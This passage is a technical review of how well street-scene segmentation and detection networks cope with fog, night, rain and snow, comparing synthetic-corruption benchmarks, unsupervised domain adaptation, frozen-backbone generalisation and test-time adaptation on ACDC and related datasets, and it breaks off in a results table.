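Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison for segmentation networks in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took networks trained on Cityscapes, from an early U-Net to recent transformers, and compared their mIoU on the 15 corruptions, each at its middle strength only, with their mIoU on ACDC. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' two scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

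| Synthetic effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy, and that researchers don't need to collect images of bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the argument. The other rows give reason to doubt it. Synthetic fog scores explain only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog (the square of 0.349). Synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog does, although ice crystals look little like fog. The correlations probably reflect mostly general model quality. Newer and larger networks do better on almost any damaged image, so a test can rank them in roughly the right order without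 resembling the weather.

The six segmenters from Yang and colleagues have scores on clear Cityscapes, Cityscapes-C and ACDC. The Cityscapes-C scores put 13 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as the ACDC average, and the clear-weather scores put 14 in that order. For these models, the corruption benchmark predicted the ACDC ranking no better than the clear-weather test did.

The average losses are similar, at 43 points on Cityscapes-C and 37 on ACDC, but the ACDC average combines losses of about 17 points in fog, 31 in rain, 34 in snow and 66 at night. A single synthetic figure of about 40 points would overstate the loss in fog and badly understate the loss at night.

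Lidar results are also a reason not to rely on rankings from synthetic weather. Abou Haidar and colleagues tested their nuScenes-trained networks on recordings from Paris, made with the same model of lidar and partly in rain. MinkowskiNet, which had the lowest average over fog, wet ground and snow on nuScenes-C, came first in Paris with 32.5%. HARP-NeXt, the best on nuScenes-C weather, scored 28.7%. The city changed as well as the weather, so the result is weak evidence about rain itself, but it shows that a network that does well on simulated weather may not do well in a new place.

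Developers care most about whether a change that helps on synthetic weather will also help on the road. Yang and colleagues' training method selects the parts of a network whose output changes least when an image is damaged, and makes varied copies of them. It raised the scores of all six segmentation models on the synthetic Cityscapes-C test, by 3.0 to 6.3 points. On ACDC, which uses real weather, the change ranged from −0.3 to +3.8 points, and four of the six models changed by no more than 0.3. Mask2Former, which gained the most on Cityscapes-C, lost 0.2 points on ACDC.

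*From Filters to VLMs* reports that a defogging network trained on Foggy Cityscapes restored detection on that dataset to 25.57% mAP, nearly matching the 25.60% on the original clear images. On the real fog in ACDC, the same network lowered mAP from 37.32% to 35.63%. It had probably learned to remove one particular kind of synthetic fog, and left artefacts when the fog was different.

Training a perception network directly on synthetic fog has had mixed results. In 2017 Sakaridis and colleagues fine-tuned networks on Foggy Cityscapes and tested them on 101 real foggy photographs. One segmenter's mIoU rose from 34.9% to 37.8%, and a detector's average precision rose from 30.5% to 35.3% for cars but did not improve for people. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019), Hahner, Dai and colleagues improved on earlier results in real fog by training on 25,000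 computer-generated foggy scenes, and improved further by combining them with the older data.

More recent detectors benefited less. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), a detector trained only on clear images slightly outperformed two trained on synthetic fog when tested on real fog. Simulation quality may be part of the reason. *SynFog* (2024), which also simulates how the camera forms the image, reports that defogging networks trained on its images transfer well to real fog. The data-efficiency study then used synthetic fog to prepare for training on real foggy images, which is less demanding than using it to replace them.

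## Adapting a model with unlabelled images of the target condition

A car with a camera can record thousands of photographs of real bad weather in an evening, but labelling them is slow. Sakaridis and colleagues report that annotating one ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* tries to avoid this work by training on labelled images from the source domain and unlabelled images from the target domain. The target images are real, so the result does not depend on how well someone has simulated fog or darkness.

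Researchers compare an adapted model with two others. The *source-only model* is trained on the source domain and gets no adaptation. The *supervised reference*, often called the oracle, is the same network trained with labels from the target domain. The *share of the gap closed* is the adapted score minus the source-only score, divided by the supervised reference score minus the source-only score. For example, the segmentation network DeepLabv2 scores 38.0% mIoU on ACDC after training on Cityscapes and 55.3% after training on ACDC's 1,600 labelled training images. An adapted DeepLabv2 that scores 45.7% has therefore closed 45% of the 17.3-point gap. The calculation is meaningful only if all three scores come from the same network. Segmentation scores below are mIoU on ACDC's 2,000 test images unless otherwise stated.

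### Adversarial alignment

Adversarial alignment assumes that a network that works well in both domains will produce similar outputs in both. Training involves a second network, the *discriminator*, and each step has three parts:

1. The segmenter labels a source image, and the ordinary training loss compares the result with the human labels.
2. The discriminator receives the segmenter's outputs for a source image and a target image, and estimates for each the probability D that it came from the source domain. Training pushes D up for source outputs and down for target outputs.
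3. Training then adjusts the segmenter to push D up for target outputs too, by adding the loss −ln D, multiplied by a small factor.

If the discriminator assigns a foggy street a probability D of 0.1 of coming from the source domain, the added loss is 2.3 before it is multiplied by its weight. Once the discriminator can no longer separate the domains, D is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. AdaptSegNet aligns the predicted class maps, and ADVENT aligns maps of how uncertain each prediction is.

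The weakness is that the discriminator only measures whether an output resembles the usual output for Cityscapes, and nothing in the loss checks the output against the image. If the segmenter labels a black night sky as building, the resulting map looks like a narrow street between tall houses, so D may be high even though the labels are wrong.

### Restyling the labelled images

Other methods change the labelled source images to look like the target and keep the labels. An image generator can do this, but it may move or erase objects. Fourier domain adaptation (FDA) needs no generator. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). FDA takes the amplitudes of the longest waves from a target image and everything else from the source image:

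x′ = F⁻¹( M·A(xₜ) + (1 − M)·A(xₛ), P(xₛ) )

Here xₛ and xₜ are the source and target images, A and P are the amplitudes and phases of an image's waves, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The mask M is 1 for the longest waves and 0 for the rest. The phases largely determine where edges lie, so the source labels still fit x′.

The longest wave in an image is its average brightness, so a Cityscapes photograph with an average of 110 drops to about 25 when paired with a night photograph whose average is 25. A setting, β, decides how many other waves are swapped. In an image 1,000 pixels on each side, β = 0.01 swaps waves that repeat up to ten times across the picture, and β = 0.09 those that repeat up to ninety times. This copies the target's overall colour and contrast, but it cannot add a pool of lamplight under a street lamp or snow on a pavement.

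### Eight methods on ACDC in 2021

Sakaridis and colleagues adapted DeepLabv2 from Cityscapes to ACDC with eight published methods. Some of these methods use a model's own predictions on unlabelled images as labels, called *pseudo-labels*.

| Method | Main technique | mIoU | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | None | 38.0% | 0% |
| ADVENT | Adversarial | 32.7% | −31% |
| CRST | Pseudo-labels | 32.8% | −30% |
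| AdaptSegNet | Adversarial | 33.4% | −27% |
| SIM | Adversarial | 34.6% | −20% |
| MRNet | Pseudo-labels | 36.1% | −11% |
| BDL | Adversarial, restyled images | 37.7% | −2% |
| CLAN | Adversarial, weighted by class | 39.0% | 6% |
| FDA | Restyled images, pseudo-labels | 45.7% | 45% |
| Supervised reference | 1,600 labelled images | 55.3% | 100% |

Six of the eight methods made the network worse. All of them had done well at adapting from computer-game images to real streets, but their ranking on that task did not carry over to ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues ran each method with its default settings, which its developers had tuned for the computer-game task, so some of the failures may reflect poor tuning. FDA's lead is also slightly overstated, because its score is for the averaged predictions of three models, one for each of three values of β, while the supervised reference is a single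 model.

The trade-offs between classes were large. CRST raised the score for sky from 44.2% to 76.8%, but lowered the scores for buses from 33.3% to 6.6% and bicycles from 35.8% to 8.6%. MRNet lowered the score for sky from 44.2% to 5.0%.

Sakaridis and colleagues also adapted a separate network to each condition with seven of the methods. In snow, only FDA beat the source-only model.

| DeepLabv2 | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
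|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 33.5% | 30.1% | 44.5% | 40.2% |
| FDA | 39.5% | 37.1% | 53.3% | 46.9% |
| Supervised reference | 52.2% | 45.4% | 57.6% | 56.8% |
| Share of the gap closed by FDA | 32% | 46% | 67% | 40% |

Fog has the smallest share, partly because of sky. The source-only model scored 31.3% on foggy sky and the supervised reference 96.7%, so the images contain almost all the information a network needs, and foggy sky is about as pure a case of unfamiliar appearance as ACDC offers. Six of the seven adaptation methods nevertheless lowered the source-only score, and the seventh, FDA, raised it by less than two points.

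### Curricula through dusk

A day-trained network does much better at dusk than at midnight, and its predictions at dusk can help to train it for the dark. A *curriculum* uses this to adapt in stages. Guided curriculum model adaptation (GCMA), published in 2019, relies on Dark Zurich, a set of recordings made along the same Swiss routes by day, at twilight and at night. The procedure is roughly as follows:

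1. Train the segmenter on labelled daytime images from Cityscapes.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled twilight photographs.
3. Find the daytime photograph taken nearest to each twilight one, label that as well, and use the result to correct the twilight labels. Roads and buildings have not moved since the daytime drive. Cars and people have, so the daytime labels get less weight there.
4. Retrain on the corrected twilight labels, together with Cityscapes images that a generator has restyled as twilight.
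5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the night photographs, starting from the twilight model.

The successor, MGCDA, is the map-guided method from the group's 2020 paper on night images. Two drives never photograph a street from exactly the same spot, so MGCDA uses estimated depth and camera position to shift the daytime labels into the night-time viewpoint before the correction.

Both methods use the segmentation network RefineNet. Sakaridis and colleagues tested versions trained on Cityscapes and Dark Zurich, which had received no ACDC images at all:

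| RefineNet | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 46.4% | 29.0% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| GCMA | 52.4% | 42.9% | 58.0% | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| MGCDA | 45.9% | 40.8% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 48.9% |
| Supervised reference | 65.7% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Share of the gap closed by GCMA | 31% | 52% | 34% | 46% | 45% |

GCMA gained most at night, as expected. Its gain of 10.5 points in snow is more surprising, and may be partly because Dark Zurich's Swiss streets resemble ACDC's. MGCDA, the successor to GCMA, scored lower in every column. When trained on ACDC itself, with the clear photograph that accompanies each adverse one, MGCDA reached 48.7%, which closed 23% of the gap.

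### One teacher–student training step

Most methods since 2021 keep two copies of the network. The *student* learns by ordinary training. The *teacher* labels the target images. Its parameters are a slowly updated average of the student's and receive no gradient updates.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, combined most of the now-standard techniques. Each training step uses one labelled Cityscapes image and one unlabelled ACDC image.

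In the first step, the student learns from the source image, which comes from Cityscapes. It predicts a class for each pixel, and the loss for that pixel is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5.

**2. The teacher makes pseudo-labels.** It assigns each pixel of the unaltered ACDC image its most probable class. The weight w is the share of pixels whose top probability exceeds a threshold (0.968 in the widely used method DAFormer). If 60% of the pixels pass, w is 0.6 for the whole image.

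**3. Mix the images.** The program cuts half of the classes out of the Cityscapes image, for example the cars and the fences, and pastes them onto the ACDC image along with their labels. It also changes the colours and may blur the result. The student then labels the mixture. Three of its pixels might contribute the following:

| Pixel | Training label | Student's probability for that label | −ln p | Weight | Loss |
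|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car pasted from Cityscapes | Car, from a person | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Cleared road | Road, from the teacher | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Snowy pavement | Road, from the teacher (wrong) | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

**4. Hiding parts of the target image.** Masked image consistency (MIC) blanks out random squares of the ACDC image and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's labels for the whole image. The student has to infer the labels of the blanked squares from context, such as the kerb on either side.

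**5. Shuffle patches within a class.** This step is new to the method. The program divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid. For each class of surface or background, such as road, pavement or vegetation, it finds the patches that the class mostly fills and ranks them by confusion. A pixel's confusion score is 1 minus the gap between the teacher's two highest class probabilities, so a pixel with road at 0.50 and pavement at 0.40 scores 0.90, while one with 0.95 and 0.03 scores 0.08. Pixels from the less confused half of the patches then overwrite pixels of the same class in the more confused half. The label map doesn't change, so the student should give the same answer as it did on the original image. One loss, L_sup, compares the student's answer with the labels. A second, L_KL, measures how far its probabilities moved. If the student gave road 0.9 and pavement 0.1 on the original and 0.6 and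 0.4 after the shuffle, L_KL is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23.

**6. Update both networks.** The total loss is

L = L_source + L_mixed + L_masked + 0.5·L_sup + 0.5·L_KL

Each training step adjusts the student to lower L, then sets each teacher parameter to 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the student's. This averaging smooths out the student's fluctuations, and after 1,000 steps the teacher's starting value still has a weight of 37%.

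Methods before ICM added these parts one at a time. DACS (2021) introduced the mixing. DAFormer (2022) switched to a transformer and trained more often on source images containing rare classes. HRDA (2022) gave the network two crops of each image, a large one at low resolution for context and a small one at full resolution for detail. MIC (2023) added the masking.

### Scores since 2021 and the part played by the backbone

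A segmenter's *backbone* is its first and largest part, which turns pixels into features that a smaller part then classifies. Backbones and adaptation methods have improved at the same time, and published scores reflect both improvements. The table draws on comparisons by Li and colleagues and on those in *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The method in the second paper is called HeuSCM.

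| Method | Backbone | mIoU | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACS | DeepLabv2's | 41.2% | 18% |
| FDA | DeepLabv2's | 45.7% | 45% |
| CMA | DeepLabv2's | 50.4% | 72% |
| HeuSCM | DeepLabv2's | 58.7% | 120% |
| DAFormer | MiT-B5 | 55.4% | No reference |
| HRDA | MiT-B5 | 68.0% | No reference |
| MIC | MiT-B5 | 70.4% | No reference |
| HeuSCM with HRDA | MiT-B5 | 72.9% | No reference |
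| ICM | DINOv3 | 75.7% | No reference |

HeuSCM can reach 120% because the 2021 supervised reference is not an upper limit. Sakaridis and colleagues trained that reference on only 1,600 ACDC images. HeuSCM also trains on 2,975 labelled Cityscapes images, uses stronger image augmentation, and builds on Refign, a method that corrects pseudo-labels using a clear-weather photograph of the same place. A DeepLabv2 trained on labelled ACDC images with the same modern procedure would probably score above 55.3%.

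The HeuSCM figure also needs caution. HeuSCM's own contribution is a learned policy that picks which classes to paste into the mixed images. With DeepLabv2, HeuSCM scores 58.7% on the test images and Refign 48.0%, a lead of 10.7 points, but on the 406 validation images the lead is 0.3 points. With the two stronger networks, the lead on the test images is 0.2 and 0.8 points. Refign's DeepLabv2 score for road is 49.5% on the test images and 91.5% on the validation images, so the two scores probably come from differently trained models.

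The share of the gap that adaptation closed can't be calculated for the MiT-B5 and DINOv3 rows, because neither paper gives a supervised score for the same network. Comparisons with other supervised networks don't show that adaptation has closed the gap. DAFormer's 55.4% matches the supervised DeepLabv2, and ICM's 75.7% slightly exceeds the 75.0% of a supervised HRNet, the best result in the 2021 paper, but a supervised DINOv3 segmenter might score well above 75%.

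Only some of the progress comes from the backbone. DAFormer and HRDA share one, and HRDA's 12.6-point lead comes from its use of two resolutions, which would probably help a supervised network too. ICM scores 5.3 points higher than MIC, but it uses a different backbone. Li and colleagues also ran MIC with DINOv3, a *foundation backbone* that Meta pretrained on more than a billion unlabelled images, and found that adding their own shuffling raised its score by 1.3 to 2.0 points. The new backbone therefore accounts for roughly 3.3 to 4.0 of the 5.3 points on the test images.

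In a second comparison, the backbone made an even larger difference. Li and colleagues could not obtain the official MiT-B5 weights, and their rerun of MIC with that backbone reached only 65.0% on the validation images. The same procedure with DINOv3 reached at least 75%. The shuffling also added 1.5 points to the rerun, so its effect looks real but small. In a simpler setup that they repeated three times, it added 1.9 points, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.6 to 0.7. Several of the leading methods differ by less than that.

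The most important missing figure is the score of a DINOv3 segmenter trained only on Cityscapes. Without it, it is unclear how much of the 75.7% comes from the backbone's existing performance in bad weather and how much from the unlabelled ACDC images.

### How pseudo-labels repeat confident errors

In the worked step above, the snowy pavement contributed the largest loss of the three pixels, although the student correctly gave pavement a higher probability than road. The update makes the student more likely to label snowy pavement as road. The teacher then moves slightly towards the student and predicts road a little more confidently, so more pixels pass the threshold that sets w. Researchers call this feedback *confirmation bias*.

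DAFormer's mIoU on ACDC is 17 points above that of the source-only DeepLabv2, but its score for road is lower, at 58.4% against 71.9%. When Refign corrected the pseudo-labels with matched clear photographs, the same network's score for road rose from 56.9% to 89.5% and for sky from 45.8% to 95.7% (Wang and colleagues' figures for DAFormer differ slightly from Li and colleagues'). The images contained the information needed to recognise road and sky, but the plain teacher had been training the student on wrong labels.

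In severe cases training collapses. Martinović, Šarić and colleagues (2026), in *MC-PanDA++*, adapted a network from Cityscapes to ACDC for panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects. With ordinary teacher–student training, panoptic quality on the validation images fell sharply midway, as the number of objects that did not exist multiplied. Their remedy has two parts:

- Each object or region that the teacher outlines gets its own weight, equal to the share of its pixels whose confidence exceeds a threshold. If 150 of 1,000 pixels pass, the loss for the outline's shape counts at 15%. The threshold differs by class and follows the teacher's most confident examples during training, since a correct prediction of a rare class often has lower confidence than one of a road.
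- The training loss skips points where the teacher's confidence is low. Among the rest it favours points where the student is unsure, because those have the most to teach.

Quality then stayed stable on ACDC. In tests of an earlier version of the method, which adapted a model from computer-generated to real street images, the two parts together raised panoptic quality from 39.6% to 47.4%.

Confidence weights remove low-confidence mistakes but leave confident ones at nearly full weight, and a network's confidence is unreliable in bad weather. Sakaridis and colleagues tested this with a variant of mIoU that rewards low confidence in invalid regions and high confidence elsewhere. DeepLabv3+, trained with ACDC labels, scored 67.8% with its own confidence, below the 70.0% it scored when the test assumed full confidence everywhere. Perfect knowledge of the invalid regions would have given 73.3%.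 The confidence of a teacher trained only on clear days is unlikely to be more reliable.

### Night

Li and colleagues found that ICM's gains on ACDC came mainly from fog and snow, and they suspect that it is less effective in severe darkness. ICM is weak on sky and vegetation. Across all conditions it scored 77.4% on sky, almost 10 points below the original MIC, although it beat MIC on most other classes. At night trees and sky can both look black, and clearer patches from the same photograph do not help much if the teacher model has confused the two throughout the image. A matched daytime photograph does help. Refign, which uses one, raised HRDA's score for sky from 85.9% to 96.1% and for vegetation from 74.2% to 88.2%.

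Dark Zurich gives a purer test of night. Wang and colleagues report scores on its small validation set and on Nighttime Driving, a set of 50 roughly labelled images:

| Method | Dark Zurich | Nighttime Driving |
|---|---|---|
| DAFormer | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| HeuSCM with DAFormer | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| HRDA | 42.1% | 54.1% |
| HeuSCM with HRDA | 52.8% | 59.3% |

HRDA's use of two resolutions raised the score by 12.6 points on ACDC but only 5.0 on Dark Zurich and 0.1 on Nighttime Driving. Higher resolution helps less where noise and underexposure have removed much of the fine detail. Wang and colleagues give no source-only or supervised scores for these networks at night, so the share of the gap between them that adaptation closed is unknown here as well.

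Self-training is also less effective on night images. The teacher starts from daytime labels and is least accurate in the dark, so its pseudo-labels contain more errors there. Fewer pixels pass the confidence threshold, which lowers w and so reduces the influence of the images the network most needs. Only a quarter of ACDC's training images show night, and images of other conditions are a partial substitute. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ on labelled images of fog, rain or snow alone, it scored between 38% and 46% at night, compared with 25% when trained on clear days and 59% when trained on night images. Night images also lack some information, which adaptation cannot restore.

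Adaptation does not always help least at night. FDA closed a larger share of the gap at night than in fog or snow, and GCMA gained more points at night than in any other condition. Scores start lower at night, which leaves more room for improvement, and a method built for darkness can take advantage of this.

### Detecting objects on ACDC

The same reservations apply to object detection. SLE-T, by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, has two stages. The first trains a large DINOv2 detector, with the adapter that supplies finer texture, on labelled Cityscapes images. This detector, the labeller, then marks boxes on the unlabelled ACDC images, and a much smaller Faster R-CNN detector trains on those boxes together with the Cityscapes labels. The labeller stays fixed during the second stage, so its errors neither grow nor shrink. If it misses a pedestrian, the smaller detector learns to treat that pedestrian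 as background.

DINO Teacher, the closest earlier method, has the same two stages but uses a larger DINOv2 network and no adapter. Adaptive Teacher is older and does not use a foundation-model backbone. The scores are mAP50 on about 100 images per condition.

| Detector | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Teacher | 62.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% | 55.2% |
| DINO Teacher | 62.0% | 33.3% | 33.4% | 49.4% |
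| SLE-T | 66.0% | 35.2% | 42.9% | 55.7% |
| SLE-T's labeller | 70.5% | 38.7% | 48.2% | 60.5% |

SLE-T beat DINO Teacher by 4.0 points in fog, 1.9 at night, 9.5 in rain and 6.3 in snow. The gain was smallest at night because SLE-T's labeller was only 2.3 points better than DINO Teacher's there, compared with 4.6 in fog and 8.5 in snow, and the small detector could hardly improve more than its labels did. Over Adaptive Teacher, SLE-T's gain was largest at night, at 5.7 points, and only 0.5 in snow. DINO Teacher had already achieved much of that gain at night, but it did worse than Adaptive Teacher in rain and snow.

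The gain in rain is the least certain. SLE-T's labeller was only 2.4 points better than DINO Teacher's there, yet the small detector gained 9.5 points. Because mAP50 weights all eight classes equally, riders (up 28.4 points) and trucks (up 23.8) account for 6.5 of those points. Both are rare on the road, so 100 images cannot contain many of them. A version of SLE-T with a smaller labeller scored 100% on buses in fog, which suggests that the test contains only a few buses.

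The last row of the table shows that the labeller, which had never been trained on ACDC images, outscored the adapted detector in all four conditions, by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Training on the unlabelled images transferred most of a large network's ability to a small one that can run faster in a vehicle. That is useful, but it did not improve on what the large network already knew about bad weather. Zhang and colleagues report neither a source-only nor a supervised score for the small detector on ACDC, so again the share of the gap closed cannot be calculated.

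### What a few hundred labels buy

At 3.3 hours an image, labels for DeepLabv2 on ACDC would have cost the following:

| Labelled ACDC images | Annotation time | mIoU | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 38.0% | 0% |
| 100 | 330 hours | 47.1% | 53% |
| 200 | 660 hours | 49.3% | 65% |
| 1,600 | 5,280 hours | 55.3% | 100% |

In 2021, 330 hours of annotation gave better results than the best of eight adaptation methods. The first 100 labelled images added 9.1 points and the next 100 only 2.2. Later adaptation methods have done better. With the same network, CMA reaches 50.4%, which is more than 200 labelled images gave, but the comparison isn't fair because nobody has retrained the 100- and 200-label models with newer procedures. Computing time matters little here. Zhang and colleagues trained their two labellers in about 6 and 8 hours on a pair of graphics cards, compared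 with 26 hours for DINO Teacher's.

Labels and unlabelled images also help with different classes. The 100-label model raised sky from 44.2% to 87.7% and pavement from 26.2% to 54.8%, because a few dozen pictures contain plenty of both. It did worse than the source-only model on riders (16.5% against 22.1%) and buses (28.6% against 33.3%). FDA, which kept all of Cityscapes' labelled buses, reached 52.3% on buses, better than the model with all 1,600 labels. It would probably be sensible to combine the two, with a small labelled set for the surfaces that weather changes most and the clear-weather labels for rare objects. None of these comparisons tests that combination for the networks now in use. HALO, which selects parts of the target images for people to label, comes nearest, and Li and colleagues list it at 71.9%, 1.5 points above MIC. Labels can also be made more cheaply by drawing them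 more roughly than ACDC's, as Larsson and colleagues did for their seasonal routes.

The adaptation methods also use some target labels. Li and colleagues chose their settings on ACDC's 406 labelled validation images, which took about 1,340 hours to annotate, twice the annotation time for the 200-label model. Some labelled target data is hard to avoid, because the training loss can keep falling while accuracy gets worse. In the 2021 comparison, six methods could be identified as harmful only because the test images were labelled.

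## Models that receive no target images, or adapt while in use

Offline adaptation requires someone to photograph the target condition before a car goes into service, and nobody can do this for every kind of weather in every place. *Domain generalisation* trains a network on the source domain alone, using methods meant to make it work in unseen conditions. *Test-time adaptation* also starts with a source-trained network, but updates its parameters as new images come in during driving.

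### A frozen backbone with a few trained parameters

Early work on domain generalisation varied the look of the labelled images, or tried to separate features that depend on the domain from those that don't. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* that a better backbone helps more. They trained segmenters on labelled scenes from a computer game and tested them on three sets of real street photographs: Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. The best of six earlier methods averaged 47.1% mIoU. A segmenter built on a frozen DINOv2 backbone averaged 61.1%, although training adjusted only the part that turns features into classes.

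Freezing a backbone preserves what it learned in pretraining but stops it from learning anything about streets. Training all 304 million of its parameters on a small set of street images can make it generalise worse. Rein, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, keeps the backbone frozen and inserts a small correction between its layers. A transformer backbone cuts the image into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers, its features. If one layer produces the features f, the next layer receives f + Δf. Rein computes Δf for each patch as follows:

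1. Compare the patch's features with a set of learned vectors, called tokens, and turn the similarities into weights that add up to 1.
2. Discard the first token's weight. If that token took 0.9, the others share only 0.1, so the tokens can leave a patch almost alone when its features are already good.
3. Pass the remaining tokens through a small trained layer and add them up in proportion to their weights.
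4. Add the patch's own features and pass the result through another small trained layer, which outputs Δf.

The small layers share their parameters across the whole backbone, so Rein trains only 2.99 million parameters in DINOv2, about 1% of the total. The table gives the average mIoU of five pretrained backbones on the three real datasets after training on the game.

| Backbone | Frozen | All parameters trained | Rein |
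|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 43.0% | 54.2% | 54.3% |
| CLIP | 52.4% | 51.1% | 57.4% |
| SAM | 54.2% | 56.9% | 57.9% |
| EVA02 | 56.2% | 60.9% | 63.6% |
| DINOv2 | 61.1% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

Rein beat full training with every backbone, though only barely with MAE. The choice of backbone made a larger difference, with a gap of 10 points between the first row and the last.

### Scores on ACDC without any ACDC images

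Wei and colleagues also trained Rein on Cityscapes and tested it on ACDC, alongside an earlier segmenter called HGFormer.

| Segmenter | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGFormer | 69.9% | 52.7% | 72.0% | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Rein | 76.4% | 70.6% | 78.2% | 79.5% | 77.6% |

Rein scored 77.6%, higher than the 75.7% that ICM reached with offline adaptation and the newer DINOv3 backbone. The score of ICM's network without adaptation is missing, and Rein's is the nearest substitute. These results suggest that most of ICM's score comes from the backbone and relatively little from the unlabelled images. The comparison is not clean, because the two segmenters probably differ in other parts and offline adaptation might also raise Rein's score.

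HRNet reached only 65.3% at night, even though it was trained on labelled images of all four conditions. Rein scored 5 points higher without any labelled night images, so at least part of HRNet's shortfall came from the network and not from information missing in the photographs. Rein's gain over HGFormer was also largest at night, at 17.9 points, compared with 6 or 7 in fog and rain. Some of the remaining night loss may still be recoverable.

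### Whether the backbone has already seen bad weather

Rein received no ACDC images, but its backbone learned from a web-scale collection of other photographs. That collection almost certainly includes snow and city streets at night, since people often photograph both. If so, night streets are outside the labelled source domain but were in the data used to train the backbone, so it is inaccurate to call them "unseen".

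The backbone comparison is consistent with this. MAE has more parameters than DINOv2, yet a frozen MAE scored below the best earlier methods, so size does not explain DINOv2's advantage. The advantage must come from the pretraining images, the pretraining method or both, but the comparison cannot separate their effects.

A better clue comes from Cityscapes-C, the set of artificially damaged street images, at its highest strength. Rein beat HGFormer on artificial snow (63.8% against 55.4%), fog and every kind of blur. It did much worse than HGFormer under Gaussian noise, which adds a random error to each pixel (6.2% against 27.2%), and under shot noise, which comes from counting photons (13.1% against 32.9%). Cameras usually suppress noise before they save a picture, so published photographs seldom contain much of it. These results are what one would expect if pretraining coverage matters,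 because Rein's backbone copes with damage that is common in photographs and fails on damage that is rare in them. However, this is one comparison between two networks, and HGFormer may resist noise for reasons unrelated to pretraining.

Settling the question would require removing the night and snow scenes from the pretraining images and training the backbone again, which would be very expensive. The answer matters for predicting performance elsewhere. If the ability came from those scenes, a good score on ACDC is weak evidence about conditions that people rarely photograph, such as half-frozen slush on a lens or the nearly raw output of a sensor at night.

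### Learning from the network's own uncertainty

Test-time adaptation has much less to work with than offline adaptation. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines the continual form as adaptation with no labels, no source images and no signal that the weather has changed, where the network is usually updated once per batch of images.

TENT, published in 2021, uses the network's uncertainty as its training signal. For each prediction it calculates the entropy

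H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the classes and p is the probability that the network gives each class. A pixel with road at 0.6 and pavement at 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67. TENT adjusts the network to lower this number, and moving the pixel to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.33. If the pixel shows snowy pavement, the entropy falls by exactly the same amount and the network becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

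TENT limits the harm by training very few parameters. Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which subtract the mean of the features in a batch of images, divide by their standard deviation, then multiply by a learned scale and add a learned shift. TENT computes the mean and standard deviation from the incoming images and trains only the scale and shift.

### An averaged teacher and random restoration

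CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, trains every parameter. It uses a teacher and a student, as the offline methods do, but the offline student also learns from labelled source images at every step, which hold it in place. CoTTA has no such images and relies on other safeguards. For each new image it does the following:

1. The teacher labels the image, and these labels are also the system's output. If an unchanged copy of the original network has low confidence in the image, the teacher labels resized and mirrored versions at seven scales and averages the results.
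2. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities.
3. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's.
4. Each of the student's parameters has a 1% chance of returning to its original value.

Although the last step resets only 1% of the student's parameters per image, 63% have returned to their original values at least once after 100 images, and 98% have after 400. The student therefore keeps little of what it learned several hundred images earlier, which limits how far both errors and gains can accumulate.

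### Fog, night, rain and snow in a loop

Wang, Fink and colleagues tested the methods on SegFormer-B5, a transformer segmenter trained on Cityscapes. They gave it 400 unlabelled ACDC images each of fog, night, rain and snow, in that order, and repeated the same 1,600 images for ten rounds. They scored each prediction as the network made it.

Later papers often stop after three rounds. Two of the best methods are ExPaMoE, from the paper of the same name (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), and CoTICA, from *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025). ExPaMoE detects a new condition from the lowest frequencies in the image's Fourier transform, the same part that FDA swaps, and adds a network module for it. CoTICA sets a separate confidence threshold for each class in each image and gives more weight to harder classes. The table compares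 both with SVDP (2024) and the earlier methods.

| Method | Round 1, all | Round 2, all | Round 3, all | Round 1, night | Round 3, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 56.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| TENT | 56.7% | 55.9% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 37.8% |
| CoTTA | 58.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% | 41.2% | 41.0% |
| SVDP | 61.1% | 61.5% | 61.4% | 44.0% | 44.2% |
| CoTICA | 62.4% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 43.5% | 44.4% |
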